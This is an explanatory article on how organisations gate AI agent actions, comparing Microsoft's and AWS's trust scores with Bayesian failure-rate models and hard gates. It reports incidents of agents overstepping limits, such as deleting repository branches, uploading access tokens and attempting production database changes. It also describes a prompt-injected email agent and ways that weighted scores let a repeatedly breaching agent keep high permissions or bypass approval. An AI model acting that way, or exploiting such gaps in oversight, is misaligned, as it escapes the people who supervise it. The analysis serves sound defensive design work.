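# Deciding what an AI agent may do: trust scores compared with Bayesian models of reliability

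## Permissions for AI agents and the two ways of deciding them

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are programs the model can call to act outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's own models, gives running code, calling other software and sending messages as examples. An organisation that deploys an agent must decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. Some use a trust score, a number built from points, weights and cut-offs chosen by judgement. Others use a probability model, which estimates how often the agent fails and how uncertain that estimate is.

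### Tools and the permission gate

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: the model, its tools and its instructions. Some tools only fetch information, such as records from a database. Others change something, for example by sending an email, updating a customer's record or issuing a refund. The model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result.

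A retailer might use an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the model requests the order record, compares the complaint with the refund policy, and then requests a payment of $40 to the customer's card. Before the payment goes out, other software can apply a rule, called the permission gate, that allows the proposed action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

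*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents inside other applications, defines the gate as a mathematical function that takes the tool, the details of the request, the current state of the run and the policy in force, and returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny". The details matter as much as the tool, since a retailer may accept an automatic refund of $40 but not one of $4,000. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out an order for the checks. Deny rules come first and have absolute priority, then allow rules approve low-risk actions, and a person reviews whatever remains. Such a deny rule is a hard gate, a condition that blocks the action regardless of any other measure.

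*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a permission gate in a working system where agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, the agents can read logs, look up documentation and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because changing certain files there could alter the agents' own permission settings. They always need approval to submit a workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

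### Why full access and read-only satisfy few operators

Most teams instead choose between full access and read-only access, according to *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A read-only refund agent can look up the order and draft a reply, but an employee still has to make every payment, so the retailer gets little of the saving it wanted. With full access, nobody may notice a wrong refund until the accounts fail to balance.

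Some errors do far more harm than a wrong refund. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents in which agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. A severe failure is one whose harm is large or cannot be undone. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible, though the company's own model, Claude, classified them. If that figure is right, a blanket ban on changes stops many reversible actions to prevent a few irreversible ones.

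Asking a person to approve each action is a middle course, but it wears people out. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. That could be because most requests are fine, but Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found more direct signs of inattention when they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 20.6% said they approve requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 56.1% would never give an agent administrator rights. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found that the commercial agents tend towards either constant prompts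 or few prompts with little control.

People also loosen the rules as they get used to an agent. Anthropic reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they have not simply stopped watching. But each user decides privately how much experience is enough to loosen the rules. Similarly, OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight of large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but gives no measure of that confidence.

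Anthropic's remedy for prompt fatigue is a second model that reviews each proposed action. In tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and let through 17% of 52 dangerous ones. These were false allows, meaning actions that the gate should have stopped or sent for review. The reviewer uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls in the current session. It doesn't consider the agent's past reliability, which is the starting point for trust scores and probability models.

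### Fixed permissions and changing behaviour

Ordinary access control checks an identity once and attaches a fixed set of rights to it. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that this works only for software that behaves predictably. They describe a "trust-authorization mismatch", in which an agent's permissions stay the same while its trustworthiness changes with whatever it has just read or planned. An agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes, but after reading a malicious message it can use the same permission to extract password-reset links. AWS similarly points out that an agent can be accurate on Monday and wrong on Tuesday because somebody changed its prompt or updated the model.

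One case in the survey dates from December 2025, when the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent could tap the screen for its owner, reportedly caused services such as WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. The owners wanted tickets or flash-sale goods. In the survey's reconstruction, the agent tapped every 50 milliseconds, and the services' defences wrongly classified the customer as a bot. The agent had valid permission to tap the screen throughout, but a check of that permission did not cover how fast it tapped.

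Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions must fail. They imagine an agent told to simulate an arbitrary program and to delete the system's root directory if and only if that program stops. Anyone who could certify in advance whether every such agent is safe could also tell whether every program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that. The proof rules out a perfect advance check for all conceivable agents. They also conclude that nobody can quantify the risk beforehand, which doesn't follow. A gate can still block the deletion when the agent proposes it, and an operator can still estimate how often a particular agent goes wrong at a particular job.

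Shi and colleagues replace fixed permissions with a ratio of trust to risk. Trust is the product of marks between 0 and 1 for things such as the source of the agent's information and the safety of its plan. Risk is the highest of three marks, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the damage could spread. A high ratio lets the agent act alone, a middling one brings in a person, and a low one blocks the action. For the phone, the calculation is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.2, far short of the required 1.2. They assigned these marks themselves and did not tie 1.2 to any stated chance of a frozen account. The ratio is therefore still a trust score, although it responds to changing behaviour.

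### Ten clean refunds

Suppose the retailer's agent has issued ten refunds under supervision, and a later check found that each gave the right customer the right amount. That check is stronger evidence than an employee's click on "approve" would be, given how people treat prompts. Should the gate let the agent issue the eleventh refund alone?

In an invented points scheme, every agent starts at 50 out of 100, gains 2 points for a clean refund and loses 20 for a bad one. Agents with 70 or more may issue refunds without asking. The score at which permissions change, here 70, is the threshold, and a range of scores with the same permissions is a tier. After ten clean refunds, a new agent has exactly 70 points and may issue the eleventh without asking. If the designer had awarded 1 point per clean refund, the agent would have 60 and would still have to ask. The ten refunds give no reason to choose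 2 points over 1. Real schemes have more parts. AWS's, for example, computes a weighted score from five measures over the last 50 actions and sorts agents into four tiers.

A probability model treats the refunds as evidence about the failure rate, the unknown long-run share of the agent's refunds that go wrong. A perfect agent would always produce ten clean refunds. An agent with a failure rate of 5% would do so 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), and one with a failure rate of 20% would do so 11% of the time. The record therefore counts heavily against high failure rates and only slightly against low ones.

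### From a record to a credible bound

Making this exact requires two assumptions about the refunds. The first is that each refund either succeeds or fails, with the same probability of success p every time. The second is that the refunds are independent, so for a given p, the result of one does not affect the next. The probability of a particular record with s successes and f failures is then p^s × (1 − p)^f.

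The model also needs a prior, the probability distribution it assigns to the failure rate before it uses the agent's own record. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, a and b. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the mean is a/(a + b). Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, a flat curve that makes every rate equally plausible. Larger values of a and b represent firmer opinions. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a textbook chapter, compares Beta(5, 5) with Beta(20, 20). Both have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from 0.151 to 0.078.

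Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying the prior by the probability of the record:

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) × p^s × (1 − p)^f = p^(a+s−1) × (1 − p)^(b+f−1)

The right-hand side is again a Beta curve, up to a constant. So updating Beta(a, b) on a record takes only addition and gives Beta(a + successes, b + failures), which is called the posterior. The textbook's example is a candidate whose support in earlier polls suggests a prior of Beta(45, 55), with a mean of 45%. A new poll finds 30 supporters among 50 voters, or 60%. The posterior is Beta(75, 75), and its mean of 50% lies between the earlier 45% and the new poll's 60%.

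For the refund agent, a uniform prior and ten clean trials give a Beta(11, 1) posterior. The mean success rate is 11/12, about 92%. The mean failure rate is therefore about 8%, which is also the probability, under the model, that the next refund goes wrong.

The mean does not show how uncertain the estimate is, but the model also gives a credible bound, a value that the failure rate lies below with a stated posterior probability. Under Beta(11, 1), the probability that the failure rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^11. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives x = 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 0.24, so the agent's failure rate is below about 24% with 95% probability. The probability that it is below 5% is only 43%, so an operator who wanted to be 95% sure of a failure rate under 5% would keep a person in the loop.

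| Agent's record | Points (invented scheme) | Mean failure rate | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refunds yet | 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 clean | 70 | 8% | 24% |
| 10 clean, then 1 bad | 50 | 15% | 34% |

The points system gives the agent in the last row the same score as a newcomer, although that agent has handled eleven refunds and the newcomer has handled none. The Bayesian model gives them different estimates, but its estimates for the newcomer come entirely from the uniform prior, which implies an expected failure rate of one half. Few people would expect a new refund agent to fail that often.

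### What each approach offers, and what to ask of it

Almost anyone can read a trust score. A manager can see that an agent has 70 points and needs 70, and can change the rule by editing a number. AWS treats its weights and tier boundaries as configuration, and looking up an agent's current tier typically takes a few milliseconds. A score can also include measures that have no natural pass or fail, such as how consistently an agent uses its tools. A probability model produces figures with a definite meaning, which an operator can later compare with what the agent did. It also states its assumptions explicitly, so others can dispute them. The two methods differ little in speed, since a Beta update needs only two running counts.

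Both kinds of rule have to work with little evidence, because there is usually little for a new or recently changed agent. Rare, severe failures are even harder to assess. An agent that makes a ruinous mistake once in 1,000 refunds will complete ten refunds without such a mistake 99% of the time, so ten clean refunds barely distinguish it from an agent that never makes one.

Starting assumptions can also decide the outcome. If the retailer starts from Beta(9, 1), a prior with a mean success rate of 90%, the same ten refunds bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 15% instead of 24%. If the points scheme starts agents at 40 instead of 50, the agent ends on 60 and has to ask. Someone also has to pick the threshold, such as 70 points or a 5% failure rate, either by feel or by weighing the cost of a wrong refund against the cost of an employee's time. If a refund goes wrong, the retailer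 may have to justify the permission to a customer or an auditor by explaining the evidence and assumptions behind it.

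## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: a trust score from 0 to 1,000

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that controls what AI agents may do. It gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2 April 2026), argues for a score that changes with the agent's behaviour instead of a fixed label of "trusted" or "untrusted".

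The toolkit intercepts each action before it runs. A policy engine checks the action against rules the operator has written, which can take the agent's score into account. Microsoft's pages contain three different methods for calculating the score, and an agent's permissions can depend on which one the operator installs.

### How a score unlocks permissions

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* divides the scale into five tiers:

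| Tier | Score | Typical permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900–1,000 | Full access, production deployments, delegation to other agents |
| Trusted | 700–899 | Write access, sensitive data |
| Standard | 500–699 | Read access, non-sensitive writes |
| Probationary | 300–499 | Read-only, few tools, every action logged |
| Untrusted | 0–299 | Blocked or confined to a sandbox |

An operator can also set a threshold for each kind of action. The guide offers three sample sets of thresholds. Deploying software requires a score of 800 in the conservative set, 700 in the moderate one and 500 in the permissive one. Sending email requires 700, 600 and 400, respectively.

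The score also places the agent in an execution ring. The idea comes from processors, which use rings to keep ordinary programs away from the core of the operating system. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on a Microsoft blog (mosiddi, 2026), describes four rings. Agents with 900 points or more are in Ring 0, where they have full system access and can modify policies. Ring 1 starts at 700 and offers elevated tools and coordination with other agents. Ring 2 starts at 400 and offers standard tools within an assigned scope. All other agents are in Ring 3, which is read-only. If a Ring 2 agent attempts a Ring 1 operation, the software blocks the operation.

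### Three rules for one score

The calibration guide computes the score as a weighted sum of four marks, each between 0 and 1,000:

score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

Each mark starts from 1,000 and loses a fixed number of points when something goes wrong. A policy violation takes 50 points off compliance and 17.5 off the agent's weighted total; a failed task takes 100 off task success and 25 off the total; an anomaly, such as a sudden burst of activity, takes 200 off behaviour and 50 off the total; and expired credentials take 200 off identity and 30 off the total. Expired credentials therefore lower the total more than a policy violation does, although the guide calls the deduction for a violation a "hard penalty".

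The deductions also depend on the number of failures, regardless of how much work the agent has done. Taken literally, the rule reduces the task mark to zero after ten failed tasks, whether the agent attempted 20 tasks or 1,000. A smaller problem is that the guide's sample report shows a total of 750, while the formula gives 772.5 for the same four marks.

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit's identity and trust component, uses five measures instead. Policy compliance and security each have a weight of 25%, output quality has 20%, and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents have 15% each. Every measure is an exponential moving average, which gives recent events more weight than old ones. Each event sends a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), and the software updates the measure with a factor of 0.1:

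new mark = 0.9 × old mark + 0.1 × signal

Each signal's influence on the score halves after about seven more signals, and the latest 22 account for about 90% of the weight. An agent's first thousand clean actions therefore have little effect on its score once it has taken a few dozen more.

Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* gives the same rule and shows which events affect which measures. A successful task counts as a 1 for both policy compliance and output quality. A failed task counts as a 0 for output quality only, because the agent may still have followed the rules. An attempt to reach a forbidden external address counts as a 0 for security only.

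The toolkit's version for the Rust programming language is much simpler. In *agentmesh 3.2.2*, an agent starts at 500, gains 10 points for each success and loses 50 for each failure. The software multiplies the score by 0.95 for every hour since the last update. An operator can change all of these numbers.

There are other rules besides these three. Microsoft's introductory tutorial, *Trust and Identity*, lists four components whose weights add up to only 85%. The page for the Python package, *agentmesh-platform*, gives an example in which an agent rises from 820 to 838 by gaining 10 points for compliance, 5 for success and 3 for the absence of violations.

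### Where the rules disagree

The largest disagreement is over idle agents. The lower half of this table shows what happens to an agent that has a perfect score of 1,000 and then stops working.

| | Calibration guide | Specification | Rust package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 200 to 600, by origin | 500 | 500 |
| Loss while idle | 2 points a day after the first week | 2 points an hour | 5% an hour |
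| Score after 16 hours | 1,000 | 968 | 440 |
| Score after 7 days | 1,000 | 664 | 0 |
| Score after 30 days | 954 | 100 | 0 |

Under the Rust rule, an agent that finishes work at 5 p.m. with a perfect score has 440 points at 9 the next morning. The software returns the starting score of 500 for any agent with no record. The retailer could therefore raise its best agent's score by deleting the agent's history.

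An agent's score can fall even when its work is steady and flawless. An agent that issues one refund an hour loses 5% of its score each hour and then gains 10 points. The loss and the gain cancel at 200 points, so an agent that starts at 500 sinks to about 200 and ends up "untrusted". This way of discounting old evidence mostly measures how busy the agent is. Old evidence does deserve less weight when an agent may have changed, but there are other ways to discount it.

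Starting scores differ too. The specification gives every new agent 500 points. The guide gives 600 to an agent with a registered identity and a verified sponsor, meaning a person who answers for it. An agent without a sponsor gets 450, and one found running unregistered gets 200. Under the moderate thresholds, the sponsored agent may send email before it has completed a single task. That permission depends on who vouches for the agent, not on how well it writes emails. mosiddi writes that new agents start in Ring 3 and "earn their way up", but a starting score of 500 would put them in Ring 2 of the post's own scheme.

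The tier limits also differ between documents. The specification agrees with the guide, but the monitoring tutorial starts the standard tier at 400 and the probationary tier at 200. An agent with 450 points is therefore "standard" in the tutorial and "probationary" in the other two. The rings changed more drastically in May, when Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) set new conditions on a scale from 0 to 1. No score gives access to Ring 0. Ring 1 requires a score above 0.95 plus "consensus", and Ring 2 requires one above 0.60. If 920 points correspond to 0.92, an agent with that score could modify policies under the April scheme but is now limited to Ring 2.

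Later versions have not resolved these differences. The May specification requires all five language versions of the toolkit to conform to it. It describes one of the differences, a limit of 400 for "standard" when two agents verify each other's identity, as deliberate. But the release notes in Microsoft's *Releases* list no work on reconciling the scoring rules up to version 4.1.0, of 9 June 2026. They also describe the rings as "stubs", or placeholders, until version 3.6.0 in May.

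The Rust package still departed from the written rules after that. In Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, one of the checks between agents compares the required score with a number the other agent reports about itself. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), another of the specifications, forbids using self-reported scores in access decisions.

### An agent that fails one time in seven

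The Rust rule has a simple long-run behaviour if the agent works fast enough for the hourly decay to be negligible. Let q be the agent's failure rate. An average action then changes the score by

10 × (1 − q) − 50 × q = 10 − 60q

The average change in score is zero when the failure rate q is 1/6, or about 17%. An agent that fails less often than this gains points on average and drifts to the top of the scale, while one that fails more often drifts to the bottom.

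Suppose the retailer's agent sends one refund in ten to the wrong person or for the wrong amount. It gains 4 points per refund on average, so it climbs from 500 to 700 in about 50 refunds and eventually reaches the cap of 1,000. At the cap, further successes add nothing and each failure subtracts 50 points. In the long run, this agent has exactly 1,000 points 44% of the time and at least 900 points 90% of the time, so it would be rated a "verified partner" most of the time.

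An agent with a failure rate of 1% also ends up near the top, so the score barely separates it from the agent that fails ten times as often. The score mainly shows whether the failure rate is above or below one in six. This break-even rate is the reward for a success divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty for a failure. To set it at 1%, an operator would have to deduct 990 points per failure for every 10 points awarded per success, and a single mistake would then send nearly any agent to zero.

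The default rule deducts the same number of points for every failure, however serious. The function that records a failure takes the agent's name as its only input, so a failed database lookup and a deleted production database each lower the score by 50 points. Five successful lookups offset either one. An operator could account for severity by writing extra code that sets the score directly.

### A perfect agent that keeps breaching security

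Security is one of five measures in the moving-average rule and carries a quarter of the total weight. If an agent with perfect marks on all five attempts one forbidden data transfer, its security mark falls from 1 to 0.9, and its total falls by 0.25 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 25 points. The agent still has 975 points and remains a verified partner.

If it does the same thing again and again, while the other four measures stay perfect, its score after k breaches in a row is

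750 + 250 × 0.9^k

The agent stays in the top tier until the fifth breach, which takes it to 898. After ten breaches it has 837 points. However long it continues, it never falls below 750, so it remains "trusted". The moderate thresholds in the calibration guide would still let it deploy software to production.

This happens because a weighted sum is a compensatory rule, in which good marks on one measure can offset bad marks on another. The same offsetting keeps the score high for an agent that is useless rather than dangerous. If an agent starts with perfect marks and then fails every task, only its output quality mark falls, and its score settles at 800. If it fails half its tasks, its score averages 900.

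The toolkit is supposed to revoke an agent's credentials automatically when its score drops below 300. The score falls that low only if measures with more than 70% of the weight collapse. Security, policy compliance and output quality together have exactly 70%, so an agent that scores zero on all three, but uses few resources and cooperates well with other agents, ends at 300 and keeps its credentials.

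These figures assume that nothing else changes the score. The specification also describes a deduction for "trust events", which does depend on severity. An agent loses up to 100 points for a critical event, and agents that have worked with it lose a smaller amount. Losing 100 points would bring an agent with a perfect score down to 900, the bottom of the top tier. In the monitoring tutorial, a separate component applies this deduction to its own set of scores. The closing example, which connects the main parts of the system, leaves that component out.

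### Safeguards outside the score

Some of the toolkit's other defences would stop the agents just described. Written policy rules are the most important. In mosiddi's example, any action that deletes something or writes to production needs approval from two people, whatever the agent's score. A list of denied actions also overrides any permission the agent holds.

But an operator can weaken these gates by accident. In a sample policy from the introductory tutorial, access to personal data requires a person's approval, but a higher-priority rule lets agents with 900 points or more do anything. If the software stops at the first rule that matches, as the code in the monitoring tutorial does, a high score bypasses the approval. The policy engine also judges actions one at a time, so according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, it doesn't connect individually permitted actions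 that together do harm. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by a consultancy, gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends a message on Slack.

Quarantine temporarily suspends an agent, regardless of its score. By default, a monitor triggers it after more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row, or 10 attempts to use a capability that the agent doesn't have. The last trigger would catch the agent with endless security breaches if the operator records each breach as a denied attempt. The failure limit catches only a complete breakdown, because a single success resets the count. An agent that fails half the time has less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing any given 20 tasks in a row.

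The toolkit's documents differ on how an agent leaves quarantine. In the calibration guide, a person must reinstate the agent, which returns with 300 points. In the coordination specification, the agent is released automatically after 15 minutes. The execution-control specification sets a default of five minutes and lists as a known gap that the reference software doesn't yet enforce quarantine restrictions at runtime.

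The guide also caps score increases at 50 points a day and requires an agent to wait at least seven days before moving up a tier. These limits give people time to notice problems that don't show up at once, such as a wrong refund that is discovered only when the customer complains. The Rust package has no such limits, so a new agent can go from 500 to 700 with twenty clean actions, which a fast agent can complete within a minute.

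The May version of the rings may be the most useful correction, because access depends on the action as well as the agent. Irreversible actions require Ring 1, reversible ones require Ring 2, and reading requires only Ring 3. The agent with endless breaches and 750 points would be in Ring 2, so it could still make reversible changes but not irreversible ones. This restriction works only if somebody has labelled each action correctly.

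mosiddi also describes one safeguard with a stated failure rate, a service target under which the system restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. An agent that broke policy in one in ten actions would exceed this limit, even with 1,000 points under the Rust rule. The target doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, though, such as a refund that follows every rule but goes to the wrong customer.

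### No known check against real failures

In statistics, a score is calibrated if its values match how often events happen. For example, it should rain on about 20% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain. In Microsoft's calibration guide, calibration means choosing thresholds to suit the operator's "risk tolerance". The guide doesn't give a failure rate for 700 points or any other score, so an operator who picks the conservative thresholds knows that they are stricter than the moderate ones but not how many bad actions they will prevent.

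Nobody appears to have published a comparison between these scores and how often agents later failed. Rubinlake, whose assessment covers versions up to 4.1.0, found no cited production deployments that could provide such evidence. In a test from the project's documentation, reported in maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, agents with only safety instructions in their prompts violated policy 26.67% of the time, and the toolkit's enforcement reduced this to 0.00%. That test measured the written policy rules, which can block a forbidden action without consulting the score, so it doesn't show how often an agent with a score of 700 would get a refund wrong.

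## Amazon's safety floor, and a test of weighted sums against hard gates

Under Microsoft's moving-average rule, an agent can breach security repeatedly and still count as "trusted", because its other marks keep its total high enough. In a pattern it calls graduated autonomy, AWS also adds up weighted marks, but it sets a separate floor for safety. An agent whose safety mark drops below that floor loses permissions, however well it does on everything else.

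### How an agent moves between the tiers

The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the agent's last 50 actions. It weights accuracy at 25%, efficiency at 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance at 20% each. Safety includes whether the agent respects its boundaries and uses only permitted tools. Consistency measures how closely its tool use matches its past pattern, and compliance covers whether it reasons before acting and obeys its guardrails.

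| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation, regardless of its test results. To move up a tier, it must keep its score above that tier's entry level for a full window of 50 actions. The entry level is five points above the score at which an agent is demoted from the tier, so an agent whose score hovers around 71 doesn't keep gaining and losing permissions. An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score drops below the floor or if the software detects a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent follow someone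 else's instructions.

Several hard gates apply alongside the score. A gateway outside the agent's own process checks each tool call against written policies, and one rule that forbids a call overrides any number of rules that permit it. When one agent delegates work to another, the action gets the permissions of the lowest tier in the chain. Every change to an agent's prompt, settings or tools triggers tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test stops the release.

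### What the floor prevents

Without the floor, an agent with zero for safety and full marks on the other four measures would score 80, enough to enter the "trusted" tier from below. With the same full marks on those four, an agent could enter the "autonomous" tier with a safety mark of 80 and stay there with 55.

Driving examiners in Britain avoid this problem by combining a tally with a veto. According to the UK government's *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate may make up to 15 minor faults but no serious or dangerous ones. A candidate who nearly hits a cyclist therefore fails, even if the rest of their driving is perfect.

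In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) works out exactly when a weighted sum can override a veto. Suppose that a zero on any measure should block the action. An agent with a zero on one measure can score at most the sum of the other weights, so the weighted sum can override the veto if the threshold is no higher than the largest such total. With AWS's weights, that total is 85, for an agent with a zero for efficiency. The autonomous tier starts at 91, so no agent with a zero can reach it, but some can reach the trusted tier.

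A weighted sum can therefore preserve every veto if the threshold is high enough. In Besanson's example, three marks between 0 and 1 are added without weights, and the threshold is 2.5. Any zero limits the total to 2, which blocks the action. But in a check of 264 combinations of weights and thresholds for three gates, the worst let through 48 of the 98 response patterns that should have held the action back.

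AWS does not give a value for its safety floor, which determines how many breaches the floor allows. If the safety mark is the percentage of the last 50 actions without a breach, one breach lowers it from 100 to 98. A floor of 90 would then allow five breaches, even severe ones. A floor under an average catches an agent that keeps misbehaving, but to stop a single ruinous action, the operator needs a written policy against that action.

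Employees' decisions also affect the safety mark. If they reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety mark cannot exceed 70, and its total cannot exceed 94. A total of 94 is too low to enter the autonomous tier but high enough to stay in it. An agent already in that tier mostly acts without asking, so employees would have few proposals to reject.

*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, caps the total instead. It combines ten marks into a score out of 100, but the score cannot exceed 30 if any of three critical marks, including security, is 29.9 or below. If all ten weights were equal, an agent with 30 for security and 100 for everything else would score 93, while the same agent with 29.9 for security would score 30. Any hard gate has a jump like this, so the mark it depends on has to be accurate near the cut-off.

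### What fifty clean actions show

Suppose the retailer's agent has a severe failure in one action out of 100. The probability that it completes 50 actions without one is 0.99^50, or about 60%. If it does fail, it can still complete a clean run later, because the window keeps moving. On average, it needs only about 65 actions to complete 50 in a row without a severe failure. A severe failure no longer affects the agent's score after 50 more actions.

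The window is better at catching frequent failures. An agent that fails in 5% of its actions has only an 8% chance of completing 50 in a row without a failure. But 50 clean actions are too few to rule out a 1% rate of severe failures.

An agent on probation can only read and list, so the 50 clean actions that qualify it to write are all reads. Looking up orders correctly is weak evidence that an agent will issue refunds correctly. AWS gets some further evidence by mixing artificial cases with known right answers into a small share of the traffic, then checking which tools the agent calls and in what order. AWS reports no trial of the pattern as a whole.

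### The same detectors under two rules

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared a weighted score with a set of hard gates that used the same information. The task was to judge file changes proposed by a programming agent. Detectors looked for changes outside the permitted part of the project, secrets such as passwords in the text, and interference with the project's tests.

Under the hard-gate rule, the agent may act only if every applicable gate passes. A gate that fails, or whose result is unknown, leads to a retry, a different component, a person's review, a delay or a stop. The score rule gives each detector a signal m, equal to 1 if it finds a problem and 0 otherwise, and lets the agent act only if

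w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ < τ

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights and τ is the threshold. The score measures risk, so a low score is good, unlike in AWS's scheme. Zabolotnii took weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6 from a vendor's published example.

The test set had 174 constructed cases, 87 with a deliberate fault and 87 harmless counterparts. The rule should have blocked 63 of the faulty changes outright. Some hid a secret by encoding it, and others used a link to reach a file outside the permitted folder. The other 24 needed human review because they moved or disabled tests.

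| Result | Hard gates | Score, published settings | Score, tuned in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, should have been blocked (of 63) | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Admitted, needed review (of 24) | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Harmless but refused (of 87) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the published settings, the score rule made 80 false allows. The largest weight is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.6, so no single detector can block a change. The seven changes that the rule blocked all involved renamed test files, which set off two detectors and scored 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Even a crude check based only on the file path that the agent declared allowed fewer of the changes that should have been blocked (38 of 63).

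The hard gates' zeros in the table come from a second run on the same cases, after Zabolotnii improved the test detector. In the first run, the gates admitted seven of the 24 changes that needed review and refused three harmless ones. Before either run, Zabolotnii had rebuilt the set to make each case distinct, because most of the 280 cases in an earlier version of the study were near-copies of each other.

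### When a weighted sum acts like a set of gates

The last column of the table shows that a weighted sum can make the same decision as the hard gates in every case. Zabolotnii tried all six ways of assigning the three weights to the detectors, each with 19 thresholds. Of these 114 settings, the 30 with thresholds no higher than the smallest weight, 0.25, matched the hard gates in every case.

Zabolotnii proves that this holds in general when the weights and the threshold are positive, both rules read the same on-or-off detectors, and each detector is the only one to fire in at least one case. Under these conditions, the two rules agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

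If no detector fires, the score is zero and both rules admit the change. If the threshold is at or below the smallest weight, any one detector is enough to reach it, so the score rule refuses whatever the hard gates refuse. If the threshold is above some detector's weight, the score rule admits a change that triggers only that detector, while the hard gates refuse it.

The tuned score therefore works because a clean result from one detector can no longer offset an alarm from another. The weights then have no effect, and an operator might as well use the hard gates, which are easier to explain. Besanson's condition is the same, but applies to good marks instead of risks. AWS's smallest weight is 15, so its threshold would have to be above 100 − 15 = 85 to preserve every veto.

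A weighted sum does have an advantage when detectors report degrees of suspicion. Suppose three detectors each report 0.5 for a change, and each gate refuses only at 0.6 or more. The hard gates would admit the change, but a weighted average with a threshold of 0.4 would refuse it. Several weak warnings can justify a review even if none would do so alone. Zabolotnii's theorem and main test cover only on-or-off signals, so they don't show which rule does better with graded ones.

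### Faults that no detector finds

Zabolotnii built the gates and wrote the first 174 cases. For an independent test, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, wrote 124 more cases, of which 79 were faulty changes and 45 were harmless. Codex had only the declared policy and a public description of the three gates. It did not see the gates themselves, the earlier cases or any results.

The hard gates and the tuned score admitted the same 35 of the 79 faulty changes. With the published settings, the score rule admitted 78.

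Zabolotnii then reviewed the 35 admitted changes. Two got through only because the test setup failed to create a link on disk. Eleven contained dummy passwords that the detector ignores by design, and six weakened a test in a way that a different check was supposed to catch. That left 16 admitted out of 62 changes that the detectors should have handled, or 26%. The unadjusted 44% is still relevant, because whether a dummy password counts as a fault is a matter of judgement and Zabolotnii sorted the changes after the results were known.

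The 16 included passwords split over several lines. If the detector finds no secret in such a change, it outputs a zero, as it would for a harmless change. Every rule that relies on this detector must then treat the two changes alike, whether it adds, multiplies or applies a veto. Only a better detector or a person who reads the change can tell them apart.

Probability models have the same weakness. If the retailer's checks catch only half of all wrong refunds, an agent that fails 4% of the time will appear to fail 2% of the time. As the record grows, the model's estimate will narrow around the wrong figure.

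Zabolotnii's full scheme also records what a person approved and when, partly to stop an old approval from releasing an action that has since changed. In 18 scripted sequences, it gave the expected answer every time, while a plain set of gates with no memory did so in 12. But Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected answers, so the result mainly confirms that the software follows its design. In another test, with 72 simulated attempts to merge code, the scheme and a separately written approval system with the same features both matched every label from two AI judges.

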